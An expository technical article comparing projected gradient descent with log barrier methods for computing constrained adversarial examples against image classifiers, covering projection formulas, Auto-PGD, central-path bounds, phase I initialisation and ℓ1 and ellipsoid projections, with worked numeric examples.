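# The barrier method as an alternative to projected gradient descent for constrained adversarial examples

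## What problem does an adversarial attack solve, and what does projection do in it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong class after changes to its pixels that are too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an input. Researchers mostly use attacks to measure a model's robustness.

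The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the input in the direction that increases the model's error, and whenever a change takes the input outside the permitted set, it moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. This step is the projection. The barrier method, which comes from nonlinear programming, addresses the same constrained optimisation problem without projection by adding a term to the objective that grows without bound near the edge of the permitted set.

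Take a classifier that reads an image x as a list of n pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns one score for every class. These scores are the logits, and the model predicts the class with the highest one. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute how each score responds to a small change in each pixel, which is to say the gradient. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of class i and y for the right class. The margin is

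m(x) = max over i ≠ y of fᵢ(x) − f_y(x),

the largest score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for fox, the margin is −0.9. An attack that moves the first two scores to 3.5 and 3.8 has raised the margin to 0.3, and the model now answers "dog".

The attacker also has to keep the perturbation δ = x′ − x small, and there are several ways to measure its size. For a three-pixel perturbation δ = (0.12, 0, −0.05), the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.12. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.13, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.17. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of pixels that changed, here two. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that ℓ0 attacks tend to produce sparse perturbations, and that perturbations get denser from ℓ0 to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

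### Two forms of the problem

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two ways of writing the attacker's problem. The max-loss form fixes a budget ε and looks for the worst input within it:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

Here d is the chosen measure of size, and L is a loss that grows as the model does worse. L can be the margin or, more often, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The second constraint, the pixel box, keeps x′ a valid image.

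The min-radius form turns this around and asks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to m(x′) ≥ 0 and x′ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The min-radius form is the older of the two. Szegedy and colleagues stated a version of it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using the ℓ2 norm and a wrong class chosen in advance.

To compute robust accuracy, researchers use the max-loss form to attack every image in a test set at one fixed budget, then report the share that the model still classifies correctly. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives reference budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, of 8/255 for ℓ∞ (about 3 per cent of a pixel's range), 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Developers also use the max-loss form in adversarial training, where they repeatedly attack a model and train it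 on the results.

The min-radius form carries more information because it gives a robustness radius for each input. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε, so one set of radii yields the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The whole curve matters because the curves of different models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget from the reference value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification for the customary budgets, found none, and suspect that the choices are purely empirical.

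No one can solve either problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so an attack returns the best input it finds. A weak attack misses adversarial perturbations, so the robust accuracy and radii it reports are too high. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is, which is why so much effort goes into the optimiser.

### One step of PGD

Early attacks were slow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the prediction be wrong with a penalty in the objective, solved the resulting problem with L-BFGS (a method that estimates curvature from past gradients), and then searched over the weight between the two terms. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that this slow inner optimisation had made adversarial training impractical. Their fast gradient sign method took a single step of size ε.

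PGD takes many smaller steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update for an ℓ∞ budget is

xᵗ⁺¹ = P( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(f(xᵗ), y)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and P is the projection onto the allowed set. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to minus the loss.) The sign appears because of the norm. To first order, a step s changes the loss by the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. If no pixel may move by more than α, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by exactly α in the direction of its own gradient.

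Suppose the clean image is x = (0.50, 0.04, 0.90), the budget is ε = 0.10, and after some steps the attack has reached xᵗ = (0.595, 0.005, 0.915). The gradient there has signs (+, −, +). With α = 0.025, the step leads to

z = (0.62, −0.02, 0.94).

The projection has to correct two constraint violations in this point. The first pixel is now 0.12 away from its original value, and the second is negative.

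Shortening the step until it stays inside the set can fail, as a small example in Yu's lecture slides for *Optimization for Data Science* shows. The problem is to minimise ½(w₁² + w₂²) over the segment where w₁ + w₂ = 1 and neither coordinate is negative. The solution is (½, ½). At the endpoint (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), and a gradient step of any length leaves the segment, so a method that only shortens its steps can never move from that point. With projection, a step of length η goes to (1 − η, 0) and is then moved to the nearest point of the segment, (1 − η/2, η/2), which is closer to the solution.

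### Three projections in closed form

The projection of a point z onto a set C is the point in C closest to z in Euclidean distance, even when C is a ball in some other norm. If C is closed and convex, there is exactly one such point.

Projection is easiest for the pixel box, 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ 1. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the constraint ties no pixel to any other, so we can minimise each (uᵢ − zᵢ)² separately over [0, 1]. The solution is zᵢ if it lies in the interval and the nearer endpoint otherwise, so projecting onto the box clips each pixel to [0, 1].

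The ℓ∞ ball is also a box, since it requires |uᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel separately. The two constraints therefore combine into one interval per pixel:

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ uᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

In the example, the intervals are [0.40, 0.60], [0, 0.14] and [0.80, 1.00]. Clipping z to these intervals gives (0.60, 0, 0.94) and completes the PGD step. It moves the first pixel to the edge of the ball and the second to the edge of the box, and leaves the third unchanged because it was already inside its interval.

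For the ℓ2 ball the pixels share one budget. Let w = z − x be the perturbation before projection, and write the candidate answer as r·u, with u a direction of length 1 and r between 0 and ε. The squared distance is ‖w‖² − 2r⟨w, u⟩ + r². For any r, it is smallest when u points along w, which leaves (‖w‖ − r)², and the best r is then ‖w‖ or ε, whichever is smaller. So the projection keeps the direction and shortens the length:

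δ = min(1, ε/‖w‖₂) · w.

With the same z, w is (0.12, −0.06, 0.04), which has length 0.14. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.07, the projection halves w to (0.06, −0.03, 0.02), and the image becomes (0.56, 0.01, 0.92).

That image happens to lie inside the pixel box. When it doesn't, the attack needs to project onto the intersection of the ball and the box. Liang and colleagues prove that projecting onto one and then the other always gives a permitted image, but for ℓ2 it may not be the nearest one. In this example, clipping z to the box first and then rescaling gives about (0.563, 0.019, 0.921), which is 0.0713 from z instead of 0.0700. Rescaling first was slightly better here, though Liang and colleagues observed that clipping first usually comes much closer to the true projection. They also report that, for the ℓ1 ball, projecting in turn weakened attacks enough that other researchers worked out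 the exact joint projection.

### Why PGD became the default

The method of taking a gradient step and then projecting predates 2017. Yu traces it to papers by Goldstein in 1964 and by Levitin and Polyak in 1966. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) used it to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that it works well on deep networks. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the maxima lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist.

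The method's practical advantages were probably at least as important. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and clipping or rescaling adds negligible computation. Every iterate satisfies the constraints, so the attacker can stop after any step and have a valid image. The method also has few settings to choose. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses typical ones: a random starting point in the ball, 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and three restarts.

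Still, a poor choice of these few settings can weaken the attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed step size can trap the attack on the boundary of the ℓ∞ ball. A step overshoots, the projection returns it, the next step overshoots the other way, and the iterates repeat forever. The loss can also cause the attack to fail, because when the model is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that it is rounded to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a model where this happened for nearly every pixel, so PGD made almost no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the attack without changing any predictions.

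Croce and Hein's remedy was Auto-PGD, which keeps the projection and automates the step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and adds momentum from the previous move. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far. With 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and then at shorter intervals, so the attack explores widely at first and refines later. The number of iterations is the only free setting. Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. On 43 models with ℓ∞ defences, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and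 on 37 with the plain margin loss. The average gains were modest, around one percentage point of robust accuracy.

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds to form an ensemble called AutoAttack. It remains the standard. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, relies on it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it as the reference tool. Papers on quite different subjects also use it, including *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Plain PGD is also still in use, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports it alongside AutoAttack.

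Researchers disagree about how much the automatic step size helps. Doldo and colleagues report that fixed-step PGD often does as well as Auto-PGD or better, and that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it typically comes within 1 per cent of the robust accuracy from RobustBench's ensemble. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations under an equal limit on passes through the network, and ranked Auto-PGD variants first under ℓ∞. But two implementations of Auto-PGD with different default losses scored 97 and 39.1 out of 100 on ImageNet under ℓ∞. Such details may well matter more than the step-size rule. Scionis and colleagues want to replace AutoAttack's single budget with ensembles of min-radius attacks, but for three of the four norms those ensembles include a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the radius as it runs and projects at every step.

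PGD and Auto-PGD thus both require the attacker to compute the projection at every step. Finding the nearest permitted point is an optimisation problem in its own right, but clipping and rescaling solve it in a single pass over the pixels. Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation of 1,000 or more iterations per image, which is practical only because the projection adds so little computation to each. Liang and colleagues point out that most other ways of measuring the size of a perturbation have no formula for the projection, so the attack would have to run a separate numerical search at every iteration.

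## How does a barrier take the place of the projection?

The barrier method does not need to search for the nearest permitted point, because its iterates never leave the allowed set. Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021), in *Algorithms for constrained optimization*, derive the barrier method and PGD from the same starting point. Both methods minimise a function F, which for an attack is minus the loss, over a set C. This is equivalent to minimising F(x′) + I(x′) over all inputs, where the indicator function I is 0 inside C and infinite outside it. The new form removes the constraint, but gradient steps cannot handle I, because its gradient is zero inside C and does not exist at the edge.

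PGD keeps the indicator function I and handles it by projection, which is the proximal operator of I. This operator balances lowering I against staying near the point the gradient step reached. Because I is zero inside C and infinite outside it, the operator returns the nearest point of C. The barrier method replaces I with a smooth approximation, so the attacker can take ordinary gradient steps, but on a slightly different problem.

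### The log barrier

To build the barrier, the attacker writes the allowed set as a list of inequalities gᵢ(x′) ≤ 0, for i from 1 to m. (Here m is a number of constraints, and m(x) remains the margin.) An ℓ2 budget becomes ‖x′ − x‖² − ε² ≤ 0, and the pixel box becomes −x′ᵢ ≤ 0 and x′ᵢ − 1 ≤ 0 for every pixel. The slack in a constraint is −gᵢ(x′), the room left before the input violates it. The log barrier adds one term per constraint:

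minimise F(x′) − μ Σᵢ log(−gᵢ(x′)).

The barrier weight μ sets how strongly the barrier acts. With μ = 0.1, a constraint with slack 0.5 adds 0.07 to the objective, one with slack 0.01 adds 0.46, and one with slack 0.0001 adds 0.92. These values grow slowly, but the slope of the term is μ divided by the slack, which for the same three cases is 0.2, 10 and 1,000. The gradient of the whole objective is

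∇F(x′) + Σᵢ (μ / −gᵢ(x′)) ∇gᵢ(x′),

so each constraint pushes the input away from its own edge with a force that grows as the slack shrinks. The minimum lies where these forces balance the pull of F. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares the barrier to the invisible fence that keeps a dog in a garden by giving it a stronger shock the closer it comes to the boundary.

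With a log barrier, the attacker needs only the constraints' values and gradients and doesn't have to find the nearest point in the set. However, the set must have an explicit description and an interior. Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li (2026) point out in *Broximal Gradient Descent* that projection methods can work without an explicit description, as long as something returns the nearest point.

Barrier methods are older than projected gradient methods. Shanno traces them to an unpublished manuscript that Frisch wrote in Oslo in 1955. Carroll proposed a different barrier function in 1961, and Fiacco and McCormick published a full theory in 1968, with convergence proofs and computer code. According to *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (Wright, 2005), barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s but almost disappeared in the 1970s, when augmented Lagrangian methods seemed more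 efficient. They returned after Karmarkar published a fast algorithm for linear programming in 1984. A year later, Wright presented a proof that Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of the log barrier method.

### The central path and the mμ bound

For each value of μ, the barrier problem has a solution, x′(μ). When μ is large, the barrier dominates and the solution lies far from the set's boundary. As μ falls, the solution moves towards that of the original problem. The curve it traces is called the central path.

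The standard barrier method works in stages. It solves the problem for a moderate μ, then repeatedly divides μ by a fixed factor and solves again from the point it has just found. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give 10 or 20 as typical factors in *Convex Optimization*. A smaller factor makes each stage easier but requires more stages. The method could instead solve a single problem with a tiny μ, but Boyd and Vandenberghe say in the textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* that people rarely, if ever, do this. With a tiny μ, the barrier is almost flat across the interior and rises steeply next to the edge, which makes the problem ill-conditioned and slow to solve.

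For convex problems, there is a simple bound on how far x′(μ) is from optimal. If F and all the gᵢ are convex, then

F(x′(μ)) − F(x\*) ≤ mμ,

where x\* is the true solution. The proof takes only a few lines. At x′(μ) the gradient of the barrier objective is zero, so

∇F(x′(μ)) + Σᵢ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(x′(μ)) = 0, with λᵢ = μ / −gᵢ(x′(μ)).

With these positive numbers λᵢ held fixed, the function F + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ, called the Lagrangian, is convex. Its gradient is zero at x′(μ), so x′(μ) minimises it over all inputs. Each product λᵢgᵢ equals −μ at that point by the definition of λᵢ, so the minimum value is F(x′(μ)) − mμ. At x\* every gᵢ is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian there is at most F(x\*). The minimum cannot exceed the Lagrangian's value at x\*, so F(x′(μ)) − mμ ≤ F(x\*).

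The attacker can stop once the bound mμ falls below the error they are willing to accept. The bound also determines the number of stages in advance. If the first weight is μ₀, each reduction divides the weight by κ, and the acceptable error is e, the method needs log(mμ₀/e) / log κ reductions, rounded up. The dimension of the input affects the bound and the number of reductions only through the number of constraints, m.

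### A linear model, solved both ways

Suppose the loss is linear in the perturbation δ, so the attacker maximises w·δ subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ ε². Let w have length 1 and ε = 1, and ignore the pixel box. The best perturbation is then δ = w, which raises the loss by 1.

The barrier problem is to minimise

−w·δ − μ log(1 − ‖δ‖²).

Any part of δ at right angles to w would use up slack without raising the loss, so the solution has the form δ = r·w, and only the length r remains to be found. The objective becomes −r − μ log(1 − r²). Setting its derivative to zero gives

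−1 + 2μr / (1 − r²) = 0, or r² + 2μr − 1 = 0.

The positive root is r = −μ + √(μ² + 1). There is one constraint, so the bound mμ equals μ, and no permitted perturbation can achieve more than r + μ.

| μ | Length r (also the loss reached) | Shortfall 1 − r | Ceiling r + μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.414 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 1.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.00995 | 1.00005 |

The shortfall is below μ in every row and gets very close to μ as μ shrinks, so the bound is nearly exact here. Even at μ = 0.1, the attacker knows that no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by more than 1.005.

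PGD solves the same problem in one iteration. The gradient is w everywhere, so a step of length 2 from the clean input leads to 2w. The projection halves this to w, and r is exactly 1. The barrier method computes several gradients in each of three stages and ends 1 per cent short. The barrier offers no advantage when the projection is this easy to compute, but it can also handle a set whose projection has no formula, with only a different expression inside the logarithm.

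### Constraints that must hold exactly

Some constraints are equalities, which leave the feasible set without an interior. For example, an attacker might want to keep the total brightness of an image unchanged, which requires the entries of δ to sum to zero. Writing this as two inequalities, Σδᵢ ≤ 0 and −Σδᵢ ≤ 0, doesn't help, because whenever one has positive slack the other has negative slack. No point satisfies both strictly, so the barrier is infinite or undefined everywhere.

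Boyd and Vandenberghe therefore keep linear equalities, Ax′ = b, out of the barrier and build them into the steps. They use Newton's method, which approximates the objective by a quadratic function and moves to the minimum of the approximation. With equalities, the move v must minimise the approximation among moves that leave Ax′ unchanged. That means solving the linear system

Hv + Aᵀν = −g, Av = 0,

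where g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of F plus the barrier, and ν contains one multiplier per equality. If the starting point satisfies the equalities, every later point does too. In a variant for other starting points, the second equation becomes Av = b − Ax′, and the first full Newton step restores the equalities. When the equalities are not linear, the same system applies to their linear approximation, so small violations remain and the method has to correct them as it goes.

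For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries, so Newton steps take a lot of computation in attacks on networks. Davenport and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only gradients. Every solution of Ax′ = b is one fixed solution plus a combination of directions that A maps to zero, so the attacker can optimise over the weights in that combination without enforcing the equality separately. With the brightness constraint, this means subtracting the mean from each gradient step. A step of (0.6, −0.2, 0.2) becomes (0.4, −0.4, 0), which leaves the total brightness unchanged.

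### A barrier attack on the max-loss form

For an ℓ2 budget and the pixel box, the max-loss form turns into

minimise −L(f(x′), y) − μ log(ε² − ‖x′ − x‖²) − μ Σᵢ [log x′ᵢ + log(1 − x′ᵢ)].

The attack then runs as follows.

1. Find a strictly feasible point, meaning an image that satisfies every inequality with room to spare, and choose a first value of μ.
2. Compute the gradient of this objective and take a step against it.
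3. If the new image violates a constraint or fails to lower the objective enough, shorten the step and try again.
4. When progress at the current μ has slowed, or after a fixed number of steps, divide μ by a factor such as 10 and continue from the current image.
5. Stop when μ is small enough or the iterations run out, and return the image with the highest loss.

The direction in the second step is the sum of three parts. For pixel i it is

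∂L/∂x′ᵢ − 2μ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) / (ε² − ‖x′ − x‖²) + μ(1/x′ᵢ − 1/(1 − x′ᵢ)).

The first part raises the loss, the second pulls the image back towards the clean one, and the third pulls each pixel towards mid-grey. Only the first requires the network, so computing a gradient takes about as much work as in PGD. As with PGD, the attacker can stop early, for instance as soon as the model makes a mistake.

The third step, backtracking, is essential because a gradient step has a finite length and can jump over the edge of the set, where the barrier is infinite, to a point where the logarithm is undefined. *Barrier methods for critical exponent problems in geometric analysis and mathematical physics* (2011), which applies the method to equations from physics, combines two tests that are standard in the classical barrier method. The step has to stay inside the feasible region, and the objective has to fall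 by at least a small fraction of the decrease predicted from its slope. In the max-loss form, the first test takes almost no computation because the constraints do not involve the network, while the second requires a forward pass.

In the linear model with μ = 0.1, the attack starts from r = 0.414, the solution for μ = 1, and halves every step that fails a test. The slope at the start is 0.9, so a full step leads to 1.314, outside the ball. Half a step leads to 0.864 and passes. The slope there is 0.317, and both a full step and half a step leave the ball again. A quarter step stays inside, at 0.944, but fails because the barrier grows by more than the loss. An eighth of a step passes and leads to 0.904, close to this stage's solution of 0.905. The attack has accepted two steps and tried six points. Three of those points were outside the ball, so it could reject them without evaluating the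 model.

Shortening the steps failed in Yu's lecture example because the method started on the edge of the set. A barrier attack starts inside, and the barrier's gradient turns the step away from an edge before the image reaches it.

A fixed step size does not work well with a log barrier. *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods for problems with nonconvex constraints* (Hinder and Ye, 2018) proves this for the problem of minimising u subject to 0 ≤ u ≤ 2, with a log barrier for both constraints. Near 0 the barrier is so steep that only a tiny step is safe, and a step that small makes almost no progress from the middle of the interval. If the step size has to be safe from a starting point of e^(−1/μ), the method needs more than (μ/8)·e^(1/μ) steps from u = 1 to bring the gradient below μ. That bound is about 275 steps for μ = 0.1 and about three million for μ = 0.05.

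Hinder and Ye's remedy is to limit the length of each step to the smallest slack divided by twice the fastest rate at which any constraint can change, which guarantees that the next point is feasible. A second limit, based on how sharply the barrier curves at the current point, ensures that the objective falls. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to noisy measurements of the objective and constraints. They were motivated by machinery and robots, where even one trial outside the permitted set could do damage. An attack on a digital image carries no such risk, so the attacker can try a step and shorten it if it leaves the permitted set.

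### Starting inside the set

The clean image is the natural starting point because it lies at the centre of the ball, where the slack in the budget is largest. But it often lies on the edge of the pixel box. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a black or fully saturated pixel becomes exactly 0 or 1 after division by 255. That pixel has zero slack, so the barrier is infinite and the attack has no gradient for its first step.

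The simplest remedy is to move such pixels slightly inward, for example by clipping the starting image to [0.001, 0.999]. This uses little of the budget. Even if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were at the edge, the shift would have an ℓ2 length of 0.055, compared with the usual budget of 0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attack can start at the midpoint of each pixel's permitted interval. For a black pixel and a budget of 8/255, the interval runs from 0 to 8/255, so the starting value is 4/255.

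The attacker can also widen the box a little, say to [−0.001, 1.001], and clip the final image. Clipping moves any pixel it changes closer to its clean value, so it can't push the perturbation over the budget, although it may lower the loss slightly.

The attacker can also leave the pixel box out of the barrier and clip after every step, as PGD does. *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* (2019) and *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* (2019) both describe such hybrids, in which the barrier enforces misclassification in the min-radius form and a projection keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. The attacker has to check the barrier constraints again after clipping, because clipping changes the image that the gradient step produced.

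For more complicated sets, the attacker may not know any interior point. The general solution is a preliminary stage known as phase I, which adds one variable s and solves

minimise s over x′ and s, subject to gᵢ(x′) ≤ s for every i.

Any image x′ gives this problem a strictly feasible point if s is larger than every gᵢ(x′). Boyd and colleagues suggest starting with s at 1 plus the largest gᵢ(x′). The barrier method can then reduce s and stop as soon as s is negative, because the current image then strictly satisfies all the original constraints. If the constraints are convex and the smallest possible s is positive, no permitted image exists.

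Phase I takes longer when the feasible set has less room inside it. Boyd and Vandenberghe tested it on families of 50 linear inequalities in 20 variables and needed around 25 Newton steps when the inequalities left a reasonable margin. The number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of one over the margin. They also describe a variant that gives each constraint its own sᵢ and minimises the sum, which is useful when the constraints contradict one another. On 100 linear inequalities with no common solution, the basic version found a point that satisfied 39 of them, and the variant found one that satisfied 79. An attacker whose constraints can't all be met could use the result to see which ones to relax.

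Shanno notes that, for early barrier codes, finding a feasible starting point was often as difficult as the optimisation itself. Non-convex constraints make this worse, because phase I can stop at a local minimum with s above zero even though feasible images exist. Finding a starting point is probably a smaller problem for adversarial attacks than for other applications. Most attack constraints limit how far an image may differ from the clean one, so the clean image satisfies them and needs at most a small shift to serve as the starting point.

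### Using the rest of the budget

A barrier attack always ends strictly inside the set. In the linear example, it left 1 per cent of the budget unused at μ = 0.01. Unless the loss peaks inside the ball, this makes the attack weaker than it could be. Lowering μ further would reduce the gap, but a line search at the end takes less computation.

For a norm ball without the box, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖, which raises r from 0.990 to 1 and gives the same answer as PGD. With the box, the attacker can lengthen δ by a trial factor, clip the pixels, measure the size of the result, and adjust the factor by bisection until the image reaches the budget. Ten halvings shrink the range of possible factors about a thousandfold without any passes through the network. The same procedure works for any measure of size that the attacker can evaluate and that grows as δ lengthens, even if the projection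 has no formula.

The longer perturbation usually has a higher loss, but on a curved loss surface it may not. The attacker therefore runs one more forward pass to compare the two losses and keeps the image with the higher one.

### What the bound means for an image and a network

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values and 6,144 box constraints. The ℓ2 budget adds one more constraint, so m = 6,145. If the loss were concave, a barrier weight of μ = 0.001 would guarantee only that the attack came within 6.1 of the maximum loss. This guarantee is of little use, since a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, μ would have to be about 0.0000016.

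This may not take many stages. In *Interior-point methods*, Boyd and Vandenberghe suggest choosing the first weight, μ₀, so that mμ₀ roughly equals the improvement still to be made. If the attacker expects to raise the loss by about 3, that gives μ₀ = 0.0005. Dividing the weight by 10 three times then lowers the bound to 0.003.

The bound is also pessimistic for images, because it adds μ for every constraint, including the many that are not active at the solution. For small μ in a well-behaved convex problem, the shortfall is roughly μ times the number of constraints that hold with equality at the solution. In the linear model there was one such constraint, and the shortfall was 0.00995 for μ = 0.01. If the best perturbation used the whole budget and pushed 200 pixels to 0 or 1, the shortfall would be around 201μ, far below the bound of 6,145μ. If clipping enforces the box constraints instead,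 m drops to 1, and μ = 0.01 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01. This is a good reason to use the barrier only for constraints that are hard to project onto.

None of these guarantees carries over to a neural network. The proof relied on a convex function having its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. For an attack, F is minus the loss, so the proof requires the loss to be concave in the input, which a deep network's loss is not. The gradient of the Lagrangian is still zero at the point the attack finds, but the Lagrangian may be much lower somewhere else, so the inequality F(x′(μ)) − mμ ≤ F(x\*) no longer follows.

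An example with one pixel shows how large the error can be. Let the loss be L(δ) = 0.1δ + δ² − 0.5δ³ for δ between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.6 at δ = 1 and reaches its maximum of 1.4 at δ = −1. The slope at δ = 0 is slightly positive, so a barrier attack that starts there moves right. Its solution is about 0.22 for μ = 1 and moves further right as μ falls, reaching 0.984 at μ = 0.01, where the loss is 0.59. With two constraints, mμ is 0.02, but the loss is 0.81 below the maximum. PGD from the same start fails in the same way, ending at δ = 1 with a loss of 0.6. The usual remedy for both methods is to repeat the attack from several random starting points.

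Weaker guarantees exist for non-convex problems. Hinder and Ye note that finding the global optimum can take time exponential in the desired accuracy, so they aim for an approximate Fritz John point, where the objective and the active constraints balance to first order, a necessary condition for a local optimum. Their algorithm uses second derivatives and reaches such a point in a number of steps that grows as μ^(−7/4). Usmanova and colleagues prove that their gradient method converges to a stationary point in a similar sense. Both proofs assume that gradients change at a limited rate. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Even the weaker guarantees do not strictly apply to these networks, so the evidence for a barrier attack has to come from experiments.

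## Which constraint sets make projection hard?

The computation a projection needs depends on the shape of the allowed set. Some sets have no projection formula as simple as clipping or rescaling, but projecting onto them is still fast because finding the nearest point only requires searching for a single number.

### The ℓ1 ball and ellipsoids

An ℓ1 budget favours sparse perturbations. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, an attacker could change twelve colour values from 0 to 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows how to project exactly onto the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the pixel box.

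Suppose a gradient step has led from the clean image x to a point u outside the set. Let γᵢ be the room that pixel i has between its clean value and the edge of the box, on the side where uᵢ lies. The projection reduces every change by the same amount λ, stops at zero, and cuts off whatever exceeds the room. The change that remains in pixel i is

max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)).

If these changes add up to at most ε at λ = 0, clipping to the box is enough. Otherwise, the attacker needs the λ for which they add up to exactly ε. The sum falls linearly as λ grows, except for kinks where a pixel's change reaches zero or the pixel comes back inside the box. The attacker can sort the kinks by λ, find the segment where the sum reaches ε, and solve one linear equation. Sorting takes most of the computation, at roughly n log n operations for n pixel values.

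If x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), u = (1.5, 0.9, 0.4) and the budget is 0.5, the first pixel can increase by only 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the absolute changes are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5, so the nearest permitted image is (1, 0.85, 0.45).

Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ball alone and then clipped. In this example, projecting onto the ball gives (1.25, 0.65, 0.5), and clipping turns that into (1, 0.65, 0.5), which uses only half the budget. Most of the budget had gone to the first pixel, and clipping cut back that change. Croce and Hein prove that this shortcut never gives a point further from the clean image in ℓ1 norm than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions the point is strictly closer. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore can't reach some of the permitted images. On two robust models, the exact projection improved nearly every attack they tested,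 though the older attacks gained only a little.

The same approach gives the exact projection onto the intersection of an ℓ2 ball and the box. The attacker multiplies all changes by a common factor, clips the resulting input to the box, and searches for the factor that makes the ℓ2 norm of the clipped changes equal to the ball's radius.

An ellipsoid, δᵀMδ ≤ ε², makes changes in some directions use more of the budget than changes in others. The matrix M is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, choose M so that it measures a perturbation by its components in a Gabor frame, a collection of wave patterns at different positions and frequencies. They show that the nearest point to δ has the form

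δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹ δ,

where I is the identity matrix. To find λ, they diagonalise M once, which gives the axes of the ellipsoid. Along an axis with eigenvalue aᵢ, the projection divides the component of δ by 1 + 2λaᵢ, so it shrinks the expensive directions most. The size of the result falls steadily as λ grows, and bisection finds the one value at which it meets the budget.

Projecting the point (1.2, 2) onto the ellipsoid δ₁² + 4δ₂² ≤ 1 gives λ = 0.5. The projection divides the first component by 2 and the second by 5, giving (0.6, 0.4), which is 1.71 from the original point. Shrinking both components by the same factor until the point fits would give about (0.29, 0.48), which is 1.77 from the original point.

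Each bisection step takes little compute, but the diagonalisation can be a problem for large images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a general M would have almost 23 billion entries. Kouni and colleagues avoid this with a transform that acts on rows and columns separately, so they only need matrices with 224 rows. The exact projection would then divide the coefficient for axes i and j by 1 + 2λaᵢaⱼ. Their formula for images instead divides it by (1 + 2λaᵢ)(1 + 2λaⱼ), which can meet the budget but generally does not give the nearest point.

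This set is attractive because its perturbations seem to transfer well between models. On standard ImageNet classifiers, perturbations made for one model fooled the others 74.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33.6 per cent for AutoAttack under an ℓ∞ budget. However, Kouni and colleagues matched the two sets by volume, so part of the difference may come from directions in which the ellipsoid permits larger changes.

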